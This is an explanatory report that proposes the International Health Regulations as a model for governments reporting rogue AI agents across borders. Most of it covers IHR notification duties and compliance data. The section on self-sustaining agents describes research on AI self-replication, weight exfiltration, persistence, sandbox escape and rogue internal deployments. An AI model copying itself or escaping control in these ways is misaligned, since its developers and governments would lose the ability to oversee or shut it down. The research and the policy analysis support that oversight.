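# The International Health Regulations as a model for reporting rogue AI agents across borders

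## The health rules, rogue AI agents and the case for reporting across borders

The International Health Regulations are the binding international rules on disease outbreaks and other health emergencies. A government that judges an outbreak on its territory to be a possible danger to other countries must tell the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency, within 24 hours. No worldwide treaty places a similar duty on governments for AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to take actions on computers as well as answer questions. AI agents caused cross-border incidents in 2026, including one at the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Anyone who wants governments to warn each other about such agents must design a duty to report, and the Regulations are a large working example that has been in use for two decades.

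### Rules that bind unless a government objects

WHO's member governments meet each year as the World Health Assembly. Under WHO's constitution, a regulation adopted by the Assembly binds every member automatically, unless the member rejects it or files a reservation before a deadline. An ordinary treaty binds only the governments that choose to join it, often after a vote in parliament. Phelan and Gostin (2025), in *The International Health Regulations (Fourth Edition)*, call the Assembly's opt-out power unique, and they count the Regulations among the most widely adopted treaties, with 196 States Parties (the states that the Regulations bind). Palestine became the 197th in December 2025.

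Governments do use their right to reject amendments. The Assembly last amended the Regulations in June 2024, and the changes took effect for most countries on 19 September 2025. Eleven states rejected them, including the United States, Germany, Canada and Argentina. Seven of them gave a procedural reason: their parliaments had to approve new international obligations first, and the Assembly had recently cut the time for objecting from eighteen months to ten. A state that rejects an amendment stays bound by the older text, so different versions now apply to different countries. Phelan and Gostin, who wrote after President Trump had ordered the United States out of WHO, treat membership of WHO as legally distinct from being a State Party to the Regulations.

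The International Health Regulations are legally binding but very weakly enforced. The 2024 amendments created a committee of States Parties to follow how governments carry out the rules, but its role is to help and consult, and it cannot punish anyone.

Article 2 of WHO's *International Health Regulations (IHR 2005)* (2005) commits governments to prevent and control the international spread of disease in ways that are in proportion to the risk and that "avoid unnecessary interference with international traffic and trade". Protecting trade is partly a way to protect health, because closed borders hurt the country that gave the warning. A government that expects to lose tourists and export orders has a reason to delay reporting an outbreak. Phelan and Gostin write that the 2024 amendments left the rules on travel restrictions unclear, and that such restrictions could delay the reporting of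 outbreaks.

### From six diseases to any serious event

The Regulations descend from conventions that European states drew up in the mid-nineteenth century to keep out cholera, and later plague and yellow fever. Phelan and Gostin point out that Europeans saw these diseases as arriving from poorer and colonised parts of the world, and that the conventions ignored smallpox and tuberculosis. WHO took over the approach in 1951 with its International Sanitary Regulations, which covered plague, cholera, yellow fever, smallpox, typhus and relapsing fever. In 1969 the Assembly dropped typhus and relapsing fever and gave the rules their present name. In 1981, after smallpox had been eradicated, it dropped that disease too, leaving plague, cholera and yellow fever.

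The weakness of a closed list is that a government has no duty to report a new disease. Plague, which broke out in India in 1994, was on the list, but Ebola, which broke out in Zaire in 1995, was not. According to *Global Public Health Security* (Rodier, Greenspan and colleagues, 2007), those two outbreaks prompted the revision, and the Assembly asked for new rules in 1995. The revision took ten years, and governments finished it only after SARS, a new respiratory disease, had spread between countries in 2002 and 2003. The Assembly adopted the revised Regulations unanimously on 23 May 2005, and they came into force on 15 June 2007.

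The 2005 text replaced the list with a general definition. An "event" is now "a manifestation of disease or an occurrence that creates a potential for disease", and a disease is any illness or medical condition, "irrespective of origin or source", that could do significant harm to people. A chemical accident or the deliberate release of a pathogen can therefore qualify. Rodier and colleagues, some of whom worked at WHO, saw this breadth as an advantage because the rules would apply to threats that nobody had yet foreseen. But someone must now judge whether an event is serious enough, whereas under the old rules they only had to establish whether the disease was on the list, as cholera was.

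Phelan and Gostin also record the criticism that the 2005 text has a "containment bias". It is mostly about stopping a disease at the border once it has appeared, and it does little to prevent new diseases from passing from animals to people. An AI treaty that copied the Regulations closely would have the same gap, since it would apply only after something had gone wrong.

The definition is broad, but it covers only human illness. An AI agent that spread through computers in twenty countries would fall outside the Regulations unless it also made people ill or threatened to, so governments would need a separate agreement to cover it.

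### What a self-sustaining AI agent is

A rogue AI agent is an AI system that acts outside the control or permission of the people responsible for it. A self-sustaining AI agent is a rogue agent that can also keep itself running by copying itself and obtaining computers or money without human help.

Researchers have described the second idea in two ways. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) emphasizes copying, and defines self-replication as an agent setting up a complete, working replica of itself on other machines without human supervision. The replica includes the model's weights (the numbers, produced by training, that determine how the model behaves) and the software needed to run them. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) emphasizes money, and discusses AI systems that "economically sustain and extend their own operation without human involvement". An agent needs some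 ability to copy itself and some ability to fund itself, because computers cost money and their owners can turn them off. Black, Stickland and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, broke the problem into four abilities: obtaining resources, getting the weights out of the place where they are stored, installing copies on new computers, and staying there for a long time.

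Some such agents could spread without copying their model's weights. *OpenClaw*, a popular agent framework, defines each agent in a few text files and uses a language model that may run elsewhere. *Personality self-replicators* explains that an agent like this could copy only the text files, which is far easier than moving a large model. It would depend more on outside services, though, and a company that sold it access to a model could presumably cut it off.

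People confuse self-sustaining agents with at least three other things, the closest of which is ordinary malware. Worms, for instance, have copied themselves from computer to computer without human involvement for decades, but they follow steps their programmers wrote in advance. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reports tests at the AI company Anthropic in which a fairly small model got an AI model running on eight of nine types of hardware, and argues that an AI replicator could figure out unfamiliar devices by itself. Defenders can often stop a worm by repairing the one flaw it relies on, but an agent that can look for another flaw might survive the repair.

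*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) treats the deliberate release of self-copying agents by people and self-copying by an agent on its own initiative as separate threats. If a criminal directs the agent, the criminal can stop it and the police have someone to find. But the distinction can blur, because a person might release an agent on purpose and then lose the ability to recall it, after which it would be as self-sustaining as one that had escaped from a laboratory. The owner of an infected computer would probably be unable to tell whether the agent had been released or had escaped.

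The third source of confusion is misbehaviour inside a developer's own systems. In May 2026 the evaluation group METR reported on how Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta use unreleased models internally. By the podcast host Robert Wiblin's account, METR concluded that models had the means, motive and opportunity to run small rogue deployments inside those companies, meaning copies pursuing goals the company had not set. Such an agent is alarming and plainly rogue, but it is still running on the company's machines, which the company can shut down once it notices. No foreign government has anything to report until the agent gets out or reaches into someone else's network.

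Once an agent escapes, up to three governments have a stake in it. The origin state is where the agent's developer is based, the host state is where the agent is running, and the affected state is where it does harm. One country can fill all three roles.

### What models could do by late 2026

Estimates of this ability have risen fast. In 2025 Black and colleagues published RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks that measure the four abilities listed above. They tested five leading models and found no credible threat of self-replication, although the models succeeded at many of the separate parts. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still found that AI systems could not yet reliably use several abilities in sequence, over long periods and outside the laboratory, as a real loss of control would require.

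By the autumn that judgement looked dated. Zhou and Freeman cite earlier work in which AI agents spread like worms across a cluster of powerful computers, carrying their own weights with them. Their own experiments, which Anthropic published on 12 October, tested whether an agent could run instead on cheap household devices connected to the internet. Models that are small by current standards (up to 30 billion parameters) could already do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when stringing them together. A stronger Chinese model, GLM-5.2, completed the whole sequence in simplified tests. If small models keep improving at their past rate, Zhou and Freeman expect them to reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026, with small replicators that carry their own weights possible soon after.

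The word "simplified" matters here, and Saxton (2026) gives some of the particulars in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*. In one test, GLM-5.2 spread to all eight target devices in four trials out of five, but the devices were software imitations with no login protection, and the researchers treat the result as an upper bound. In another, they linked fifteen television boxes, at about $55 each, and ran a mid-sized model across them. It produced 0.39 tokens a second, or roughly one word every three or four seconds. An agent that slow could still do damage, but not quickly. Zhou and Freeman estimate that the number of copies would take days to double, which is far slower than many ordinary worms have spread.

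*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), published the same month, was more sceptical. It examined two 2025 studies of autonomous replication and found that one, by Pan and colleagues, was weak evidence for the ability, while the other, RepliBench, was weak evidence against it. Neither study showed an agent sustaining itself without human help past realistic obstacles, such as the need to find resources and avoid detection. Both tested models that are now old, so the review is a poor guide to what the newest models can do. But its criticism about missing evidence also applies to Anthropic's experiments, which removed some of the obstacles too.

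By mid-October 2026, nobody had confirmed a self-sustaining population of rogue AI agents in the world at large. In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) sorts incidents by type and finds that two types have already happened. Agents have broken into other people's systems, and agents have broken out of the confined environments that their developers built for them. Full escape, in which an agent keeps running beyond anyone's reach, was still hypothetical on 9 October. Three days later, Anthropic's researchers said, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator" (quoted by Saxton). The "yet" seems deliberate, since Anthropic also urged people to harden their systems and "prepare to deal with a world where they are here to stay", according to ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026).

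### Why people reach for the health model

A self-copying AI agent, like a virus, can spread across borders, and the country where it starts may not be the one that suffers most. Early warning is worth more than any later response. Rodier and colleagues describe the 2005 Regulations as the product of a growing understanding that the best way to stop a disease from spreading around the world is to catch it while it is still local. The same applies to software. If the copies of an agent doubled every three days, one agent would become four after six days and about a thousand after a month. But the government best placed to give warning may also have the most to lose by giving it. A health ministry has to consider flights and exports, while a government whose leading AI company has lost control of an agent would have to consider the company's share price, rivals who would like to see the company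 restrained, and perhaps what the incident would reveal about the government's own secret work. Governments wrote the Regulations for a very similar problem, a fast-moving danger that one government knows about first and would prefer not to disclose.

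## How the duty to notify works

National governments have the duty to report an outbreak, but doctors and nurses are usually the first to notice one. The Regulations therefore cover every stage of reporting from a local clinic to WHO. They limit one stage to 48 hours and another to 24. The other stages have no limit in hours, and most of the delay can occur there.

### From a clinic to WHO

Annex 1 of the Regulations lists the abilities each State Party must build at three levels of its health system. Local health workers must be able to spot more illness or death than expected for the time and place, and to report it "immediately". Officials at an intermediate level, such as a province, must be able to confirm the report and assess it immediately. If they find the event urgent, they report it to the national government. An event is urgent if it has a serious impact on public health, or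 is unusual and likely to spread, or both.

The first limit in hours applies at the national level, where officials must be able to assess all reports of urgent events within 48 hours. Annex 1 is a list of capacities, so it strictly requires only that a government have a system that can finish an assessment in that time. *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations* (Baker and Fidler, 2006) and *IHR Key Obligations and Rights for States Parties*, by the health organisation Resolve to Save Lives, go further than this wording and treat the limit as a deadline for every assessment. The 2005 text also gave governments five years to build the system, with possible extensions of up to four more.

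Article 6 requires a government to assess events on its territory with the decision instrument in Annex 2, a short test. If the test shows that an event "may constitute a public health emergency of international concern", the government must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. The 24 hours run from the assessment even if the first case, a doctor's warning or the health ministry's first knowledge of the event came earlier. PAHO, WHO's regional office for the Americas, also counts the time from the assessment.

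The word "may" sets a low threshold. A government that notifies WHO is not admitting that it has an international emergency, and Baker and Fidler expected that WHO would not declare one for most of the events it heard about. The notification must also cover any health measures the government has already taken in response.

A state notifies WHO through its national focal point. Article 4 requires this office to be reachable at all times, send urgent messages to WHO, and collect information from hospitals, ports and other parts of government. The office acts on behalf of the state, and the article does not authorize it to notify WHO over a minister's objection.

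After the first message, the government must keep sending "timely, accurate and sufficiently detailed" information, including laboratory results, numbers of cases and deaths, and whatever affects the spread of the disease. It must also report the difficulties it faces and the help it needs. Article 6 sets no schedule for these updates, so a government could meet the 24-hour limit with a two-line message and then be slow to send the figures that other countries need.

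### The test in Annex 2

Annex 2 is a flowchart with three entry points. A government must notify WHO of even a single case of four diseases, without applying the flowchart's test. These are smallpox, polio, human influenza caused by a new subtype of the virus, and SARS. Rodier and colleagues note that this duty applies regardless of the context in which the disease occurs.

Other diseases must always go through the test because they have proved able to do serious harm and to spread quickly between countries. These are cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever, West Nile fever, and viral haemorrhagic fevers such as Ebola, Lassa and Marburg. They also include diseases of special national or regional concern, such as dengue, Rift Valley fever and meningococcal disease. Countries automatically had to report cholera, plague and yellow fever under the old closed list, but the 2005 revision made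 reporting them depend on a judgement.

The last way in is for any other event of potential international concern, including one whose cause nobody knows. New diseases enter the test here, and so do chemical leaks and radiation accidents. Officials then answer four questions:

1. Is the public health impact of the event serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
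4. Is there a significant risk of international travel or trade restrictions?

A government must notify WHO if it answers yes to at least two of the four questions. Eleven of the sixteen possible sets of answers lead to notification. If there are fewer than two yes answers, the flowchart in WHO's *Decision Instrument for the Assessment and Notification of Events* ends at "Not notified at this stage", with an instruction to reassess when more information becomes available but no date for doing so.

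Under the fourth question in Annex 2, a real prospect of travel or trade restrictions counts towards the duty to report, even though fear of lost trade is one of the main reasons governments keep quiet about outbreaks. Officials who privately expect other countries to close their borders already have one of the two yes answers that trigger the duty.

All four questions require judgement. WHO's *Examples for the Application of the Decision Instrument* breaks them into smaller ones, such as whether the number of cases or deaths is large for the place, time or population, but these examples are not binding. Baker and Fidler describe the instrument as designed to miss few real emergencies, even if that means many false alarms. They mention a British trial of a draft in which 12 of 30 events from 2003 qualified for notification.

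### Two cases put through the test

Suppose a city hospital admits nine people with severe pneumonia in two weeks, and laboratory tests rule out the usual causes. Officials cannot match the illness to any listed disease. Even if the cause were SARS, the single-case rule would apply only once a laboratory had identified the virus. The cluster therefore enters the test as an event of unknown cause. The answer to the second question is yes, because severe illness that nobody can explain is unexpected. If two of the patients have died, or if nine such cases are far more than the city normally sees, the impact is also serious. The government must then notify WHO without waiting to learn whether the disease passes from person to person.

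But if all nine patients are recovering, officials might honestly answer no to the first question. The decision to notify could then depend on the risk of international spread. That question is about risk, so a yes does not require proof that the disease is contagious, but officials may answer no because they have no evidence of contagion early in an outbreak. One yes is not enough, so the ministry would file the event as "not notified at this stage". Two competent teams could reach opposite results from the same facts, and a government that wanted to keep quiet could choose not to notify and defend that decision.

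A single suspected case of pneumonic plague in a laboratory worker requires a government to apply the test, but does not by itself require notification. Pneumonic plague infects the lungs and can spread between people through the air. Although there is only one case, WHO's examples also include events with the potential for a high public health impact, which this disease has. An infection caught in a laboratory is also unexpected almost anywhere, even in a country where plague occurs naturally. On this reading, the answers to two of the test's questions are yes, so the government must notify WHO even if it has isolated the worker, treated everyone nearby and sees no danger to other countries.

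A reluctant government could reply that one patient in isolation is not a serious public health event. It would then also have to argue that nobody would restrict travel, which is hard to believe given plague's reputation. It could also object that the case is only suspected. A footnote ties the diseases named in Annex 2 to WHO's case definitions, so officials might wait for laboratory confirmation before treating the illness as plague. This excuse would be weak, because a suspected case can still be assessed under the test as an event of potential international concern, but it could easily delay notification by a few days.

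### Unusual events and doubtful ones

If a government has evidence of an unexpected or unusual event on its territory and thinks it may be an international emergency, Article 7 requires it to give WHO "all relevant public health information". As elsewhere in the Regulations, the cause makes no difference. Article 6 also applies in full, including its 24-hour limit. The two duties overlap a good deal, since whether an event is unusual is already one of the four questions. Article 7 seems to matter most for how much a government discloses, because a government that named the disease but held back relevant laboratory findings would be in breach.

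Article 8 covers events that a government does not have to notify, especially when it lacks the information to complete the test. The government can tell WHO about the event through the focal point, consult on suitable health measures, and ask for help assessing the evidence.

Confidentiality is meant to make such early contact easier. Under Article 11, WHO uses what it learns from a notification or a consultation to verify and assess the event and to help the government concerned. It may not make the information generally available to other governments, unless the government agrees, until one of these conditions holds:

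- The Director-General has declared an international emergency.
- WHO has confirmed that the disease or contamination has spread internationally.
- There is evidence that control measures are unlikely to work, or that the government cannot carry them out.
- The movement of travellers or goods calls for international control measures at once.

WHO must consult the government with the outbreak before sharing anything. It may inform the public only if other information about the event is already public and people need an authoritative account. These rules make early reporting less damaging for that government, but its neighbours may learn of the outbreak later.

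### A month without a missed deadline

An invented outbreak shows how much time can pass while everyone respects the limits.

| Date | What happens | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | A district hospital admits the first patient with severe pneumonia. | None, since one case is not above the expected level |
| 9 March | A doctor notices a fifth similar case and calls the district health office. | "Immediately" |
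| 12 March | Tests for common causes come back negative, and the district office reports to the province. | "Immediately" |
| 19 March, 9 a.m. | Provincial officials have visited the hospital. They judge the cluster urgent and report it to the health ministry, which houses the focal point. | "Immediately"; the 48 hours start |
| 21 March, 8 a.m. | The ministry answers yes to one question (unusual) and lacks the information to answer the others. It does not notify WHO. | 48 hours, met; none for reassessing |
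| 30 March, 10 a.m. | The ministry learns that two nurses have fallen ill. | The 48 hours start again |
| 1 April, 9 a.m. | The ministry reassesses the event and answers yes to three questions. | 48 hours, met; the 24 hours start |
| 2 April, 8 a.m. | The focal point notifies WHO. | 24 hours, met |

WHO hears about the outbreak 32 days after the first admission and 24 days after the doctor's call. The Regulations don't say how many hours or days count as "immediate", so a critic could argue that the province's week was too long. An AI agent whose copies doubled every three days would have gone from one copy to 256 in the 24 days between the doctor's call and the notification.

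Outsiders also cannot easily check when the 24 hours began. Only the ministry knows when it finished its assessment, and it could call its work of 1 April preliminary and take even longer. Resolve to Save Lives counts from the "initial assessment", which would make such a delay harder to justify, but the word "initial" does not appear in Article 6.

### How the Director-General declares an emergency

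Under Article 12, only WHO's Director-General can declare a public health emergency of international concern, so notification alone does not create one. WHO defines such an emergency as an extraordinary event that puts other states at risk through the international spread of disease and potentially requires a coordinated international response.

A Director-General who thinks an event qualifies first consults the government of the country where it is happening. If the two agree, the Director-General asks an Emergency Committee of outside experts what WHO should recommend. If they do not agree within 48 hours, the matter goes through the committee procedure in Article 49, and the Director-General makes the final decision. The government can therefore argue against a declaration but cannot veto one. At least one committee member should be an expert nominated by the affected state. The state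 may also present its case to the committee but may not ask for a postponement to do so.

The Director-General must weigh the government's information, the Annex 2 test, the committee's advice and the scientific evidence. The Director-General must also weigh the risk to human health, the risk of international spread and the risk of interference with international traffic, so WHO too has to consider possible disruption to trade and travel.

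After a declaration, the Director-General issues temporary recommendations. In them, WHO might advise the country with the outbreak to screen departing travellers, or advise other countries to leave their borders open. The recommendations expire after three months unless the Director-General extends them, and they cannot outlast the second World Health Assembly after the declaration. WHO can also offer the affected government more help, including international experts on site. The declaration lifts the confidentiality rule, so WHO can share the government's information with everyone.

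Article 1 defines temporary recommendations as "non-binding advice", and Article 43 lets governments go further than WHO recommends if they meet certain conditions. Governments must give WHO information, but each government largely decides for itself what to do with the information WHO receives.

### What governments changed in 2024, and what they dropped

The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) marks each insertion and deletion in the 2024 amendments and shows only small changes to notification.

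| Provision | Change |
|---|---|
| Article 4 | Each government must name a National IHR Authority to coordinate how it carries out the Regulations. The focal point can fill this role. |
| Article 6 | WHO must alert any other international organisation whose field a notification touches. The old text named only the International Atomic Energy Agency. The 24-hour limit stays the same. |
| Article 7 | None. |
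| Article 8 | A government that does not have to notify "should" keep WHO advised and consult it "in a timely manner". The old word was "may". |
| Article 9 | None. |
| Article 10 | If a government turns down WHO's offer to help assess an event, and the risk is large enough, WHO "should" tell other states what it knows. The old word was "may". |
| Article 11 | The first condition for sharing information now mentions a pandemic emergency. |
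| Article 12 | The Director-General must decide whether an international emergency is also a pandemic emergency. The wording now allows for events in several countries at once. |
| Annex 2 | The general category now mentions clusters of severe acute respiratory disease of unknown or novel cause. |

The new wording on respiratory disease describes how COVID-19 first came to light in Wuhan in December 2019. It mostly adds emphasis, because the test already covered events of unknown cause.

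A pandemic emergency is a new, higher level of international emergency. It must be caused by a communicable disease, and each of three things must be happening or at high risk of happening: the disease spreads widely to and within several countries, it overwhelms their health systems, and it causes substantial social or economic disruption. The event must also require rapid, equitable and enhanced international action that involves the whole of government and society. The new level adds nothing to the duty to notify, and the articles on recommendations and on access to medicines treat both levels alike.

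WHO's *Article-by-Article compilation of proposed amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2023) records several governments' proposals for stricter deadlines, which are not in the final text. Russia and Malaysia proposed that a government must assess an event within 48 hours of its focal point receiving the information, and India, the United States and New Zealand proposed nearly the same. This would have moved the 48-hour limit from the list of capacities in Annex 1 to Article 6, making it a direct duty. Japan proposed that a government without enough information to complete the test must consult WHO within 72 hours.

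The 48-hour proposal would have changed nothing in the invented outbreak, because the ministry finished both of its assessments in time. The longest delays came below the national level, before the focal point had heard anything. Baker and Fidler had predicted in 2006 that local and intermediate officials would affect the speed of reporting more than national ones. Japan's proposal would have required the ministry to contact WHO by 22 March, eleven days earlier than it did.

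Other proposals also failed. The United States and Malaysia wanted to reverse the rule in Article 11, so that WHO would have to share information once one of the conditions was met. The European Union wanted a deadline for handing over samples and genetic material from an outbreak, while a group of African states opposed any duty to share genetic data until governments had agreed on how to share the benefits. India, the United States, South Korea and Malaysia proposed an intermediate alert for events that needed attention but were not emergencies. Governments instead added an alert level above the existing one, which does little for early warning.

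The United States, one of the eleven states that keep the older wording, announced its rejection on 18 July 2025, a day before the deadline. According to *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025), a press release from the US health department (HHS), the amended rules would let WHO order lockdowns and travel restrictions around the world. The text does not support this, because the amendments still define recommendations as non-binding advice. HHS also complained that the amendments did too little about political influence and censorship during outbreaks, especially by China. This complaint is better supported, because the amendments did not change the time limits for governments, although the United States had proposed stricter ones two years earlier. A state can withdraw its rejection at any time. Until the United States does so, it "may" consult WHO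 when it is unsure about an outbreak, while most other states "should".

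## How well governments have complied

An outbreak can go unreported for three reasons. Officials may apply the Annex 2 test honestly and get the wrong answer. They may never hear of the outbreak, because nobody between the clinic and the ministry noticed it or passed the news on. Or they may know that they should notify WHO and choose not to. Clearer wording would reduce honest mistakes, and funding for laboratories would help ministries detect outbreaks, but neither would do much to stop a minister from concealing an outbreak to protect tourism. Researchers have measured the test's errors fairly precisely, but the evidence on concealment is weaker because most of the figures come from surveys that ask officials to admit to it.

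### How often the test is wrong

*Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases* (Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues, 2012) evaluated Annex 2 the way doctors evaluate a screening test, using 175 past events from a published list of emerging infectious diseases. One investigator answered Annex 2's four questions for each event, using only the information available at the time. Three outside experts, who did not know the investigator's answers, then judged with hindsight whether each event had been of international concern.

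| | Of international concern | Not of international concern | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test says notify | 44 | 80 | 124 |
| Test says do not notify | 2 | 49 | 51 |
| Total | 46 | 129 | 175 |

The test caught 44 of the 46 real threats, which is a sensitivity of 96%. It correctly passed over only 49 of the other 129 events, a specificity of 38%. Of its 124 alarms, 44 were real, or 35%. (The paper prints 35.8%, which does not quite match its own counts.)

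A missed epidemic does far more harm than an unnecessary notification to the WHO, so Edelstein and colleagues accept two false alarms in three as long as governments send few notifications. They warn that false alarms could become a problem if governments began to use the test routinely.

The 35% also depends heavily on how common real threats are. They made up about a quarter of the events in this sample, which is a high share. If only 1 event in 100 were a real threat, 10,000 events would include 100 real ones, and the test would catch about 96 of them. It would also flag 62% of the other 9,900, or roughly 6,140, so only 1.5% of the alarms would be real.

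| Real threats among all events | Alarms that are real | False alarms for each real one |
|---|---|---|
| 26% (the study) | 35% | 2 |
| 5% | 7.5% | 12 |
| 1% | 1.5% | 64 |
| 0.1% | 0.15% | 650 |

A yes from the test multiplies the odds that an event is a real threat by only about 1.5 (96% divided by 62%), whatever the odds were beforehand. A no is much more informative because it divides them by nearly nine. Annex 2 misses very few dangerous events but also flags most of the harmless ones, so someone still has to check the events it flags. A similar test for AI agents would have its own error rates, but the same arithmetic would apply. If one security incident in a thousand involved a self-sustaining agent, a test with Annex 2's error rates would produce hundreds of false reports for each true one.

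Results in practice are probably better than the table suggests. The investigator applied the criteria rigidly, whereas working officials discard obviously minor events before they use the flowchart. Nearly a third of the sample concerned drug resistance, and only 40% concerned a new pathogen. A more awkward limitation is that the experts judged each event on hindsight versions of the same four questions, so the study can show how well an official predicts the answers but not whether those are the right questions.

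Most of the errors came from the two most vaguely worded criteria, seriousness and unusualness. The investigator and the experts agreed on whether an event was serious only 50% of the time, and on whether it was unusual 58% of the time. They agreed far more often about international spread (81%) and about travel or trade restrictions (96%). Edelstein and colleagues suggest tightening the first two criteria if governments want fewer false alarms.

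In *Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?*, Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues tested whether different governments would agree on which events to report. Over the winter of 2009–10, national focal points in 142 countries assessed ten invented events, which seven experts had also judged. On the five events that the experts considered notifiable, a median of 82% of the focal points agreed with them. On the four that the experts considered not notifiable, the median was 51%. The experts disagreed about the tenth, an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease in animals.

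The 82% figure means that, for a typical event that experts thought a government must report, nearly one office in five did not give that answer, even though the exercise was anonymous and no exports were at stake. The rules require notification when two or more criteria are met, and 64% of the offices broke this rule at least once. On balance they erred towards not notifying, since 71% of the assessments found two or more criteria met but only 66% concluded that the government had to notify.

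One of the invented events was a cluster of pneumonia that had killed health workers, much like early SARS. The offices were almost evenly split on whether it posed a significant risk of international spread. Most would still have notified WHO, because the cluster was plainly serious and unusual. In milder cases, like the nine recovering patients in the earlier example, an office's view of the risk of spread could have determined whether it notified WHO.

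### Outbreaks that governments do not see

A ministry needs surveillance data to apply even a perfect test. Governments had until June 2012 to build the surveillance system that Annex 1 describes, and many missed the date. According to WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2013), those that asked received extensions to June 2014, and WHO expected many of them to ask again. The last extension that the Regulations allow would have run out in 2016.

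Since then the main check has been an annual questionnaire in which governments score their own abilities. Nearly all of them return it. WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) counts 194 forms from 196 States Parties for 2023. Ramakrishnan (2026), writing for the advocacy group Third World Network in *WHA79 Documents reveal fragmented nature of the WHO’s Work in Health Emergencies*, reports 191 out of 197 for 2025. The scores are less impressive. The average in WHO's Western Pacific Region was 68% in 2021, 72% in 2022 and 66% in 2023, more than a decade after the original deadline. The six-point fall in 2023 could mean that surveillance got worse or that governments scored themselves more candidly.

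Outside experts can check these scores through a joint external evaluation, but only if the government volunteers for one. WHO helped 19 African countries carry out such evaluations in 2023. Syria and Yemen had their first that year, sixteen years after the Regulations came into force. Ramakrishnan complains that WHO, in its account of 2025, gives the number of questionnaires returned but does not say which abilities had improved.

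Focal points can also lack information held elsewhere in their own governments. The Regulations cover chemical leaks, radiation and contaminated food, but most focal points sit in health ministries and depend on other departments to tell them about these events. Anema, Druyts and colleagues (2012), in *Descriptive review and evaluation of the functioning of the International Health Regulations*, surveyed 133 focal points in 2009 and 2010. Of these, 95% could get data on a new type of influenza, but only 29% could get data on a radiation spill. Agriculture departments supplied surveillance data to 58% of the focal points, national security agencies to 17% and energy departments to 6%.

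*A survey of International Health Regulations National Focal Points experiences* (Packer, Halabi and colleagues, 2021) found that about one focal point office in ten had no system to make it reachable at all hours, although Article 4 requires this. Only 55% of respondents thought that most or all of their colleagues in other ministries knew how and when to contact the focal point. This second problem would probably be worse for a government that wanted to report AI incidents, because the first people to know might work for a company, a telecoms regulator or an intelligence agency.

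### How many days it takes

*Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014* (Kluberg, Mekaru and colleagues, 2016) reconstructed the timelines of 347 outbreaks that WHO had announced on its public news page, starting each from the first patient's symptoms or first visit to a doctor.

| Milestone | Median days from the start |
|---|---|
| Someone discovers the outbreak | 20 |
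| Someone communicates it publicly | 32 |
| A laboratory confirms the cause | 36 |
| WHO publishes a report | 49 |

Regions differed a great deal. The median time to discovery was 27 days in Africa and 5 in the Western Pacific.

Delays shrank after the Regulations came into force in 2007, mainly at the stage of discovery. An outbreak that nobody had yet noticed was 84% more likely to be discovered on any given day than before. No outbreak went undiscovered for more than 102 days after the change, compared with two or three a year before it. Public communication also seemed to speed up, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

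It is unclear how much of the improvement the Regulations caused. When Kluberg and colleagues repeated the comparison with other dividing dates, the gain in discovery was largest for June 2005, two years before the rules took effect. By then, SARS had frightened governments into improving surveillance, and the internet was making local news easier to find. The Regulations could still have contributed, because governments had adopted the new text in May 2005 and may have begun preparing for it.

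Governments usually notify WHO in private, and none of these milestones marks when they did. Impouma, Roelens and colleagues (2020) could measure the timing of notification in *Measuring Timeliness of Outbreak Response in the World Health Organization African Region* because they had access to WHO's own database. They studied 296 outbreaks from 2017 to 2019, though many records lacked one or more dates. Over those three years, the median time from the first case until national authorities learned of the outbreak fell from 14 days to 4, while the median time from then until they notified WHO rose from 1 day to 4.

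African governments found outbreaks much sooner but then took longer to report them. They may have become more reluctant to report, or they may have needed the extra time to find out what they were dealing with, since a government knows less about an outbreak on the fourth day than on the fourteenth. WHO still heard about outbreaks roughly a week earlier, if one simply adds the median times for detection and reporting. A four-day gap between detection and reporting is not in itself a breach, because the 24-hour limit starts only when officials finish their assessment.

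Unofficial sources often published outbreak reports before WHO did. *ProMED-mail* is a reporting service in which experts screen news and messages about outbreaks from around the world. *Is the reporting timeliness gap for avian flu and H1N1 outbreaks* matched 322 influenza reports from 2003 to mid-2009 and found that *ProMED-mail* published them about four days before WHO on average. Its longest lead was 54 days, but WHO was sometimes ahead, once by 37 days. The comparison covers only publication, and WHO may have known about some of these outbreaks from confidential notifications while it was still checking the facts.

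### Officials who know and do not tell

In the survey by Anema and colleagues, 89% of focal points, the people who send notifications, called the 24-hour deadline reasonable. Yet 40% needed clearance from two or three other people or offices before they could contact WHO. An official who finishes an assessment on Friday evening may therefore spend the whole 24 hours looking for signatures, and each person who must sign has a chance to object.

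Packer and colleagues ran their survey in October and November 2019, just before COVID-19, and 121 of the 196 focal points replied. More than a third said that officials in other ministries or agencies had to clear their notifications. Article 6 requires countries to notify WHO within 24 hours of determining that an event is notifiable. Asked how quickly they usually did so, 69% said within 24 to 48 hours and 28% said 48 to 72 hours. The 28% were describing routine breaches of the deadline. Most of the 69% were too, if taken literally, although some may have meant any time up to 48 hours.

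Only 5% of respondents, about six offices, said they had ever decided not to notify WHO of a potential emergency. The true rate of concealment could be lower or higher. Some of the reasons they gave were innocent or bureaucratic: one office had judged the outbreak to be local, and another had applied the test too late. Only one of the answers that Packer and colleagues quote, "maybe fear of its impact", comes close to admitting concealment. But WHO had commissioned the survey and helped administer it, so a government with something to hide had good reason to answer no, or to be among the 75 that did not reply.

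The answers about what can affect timely reporting are more revealing, perhaps because they did not require anyone to admit to anything.

| Factor | Share of focal points citing it |
|---|---|
| How WHO will use the information, such as passing it to other countries | 53% |
| Confidentiality of reports to WHO | 45% |
| Lack of authority to notify | 41% |
| Political challenges | 41% |
| Damage to the country's public image | 40% |
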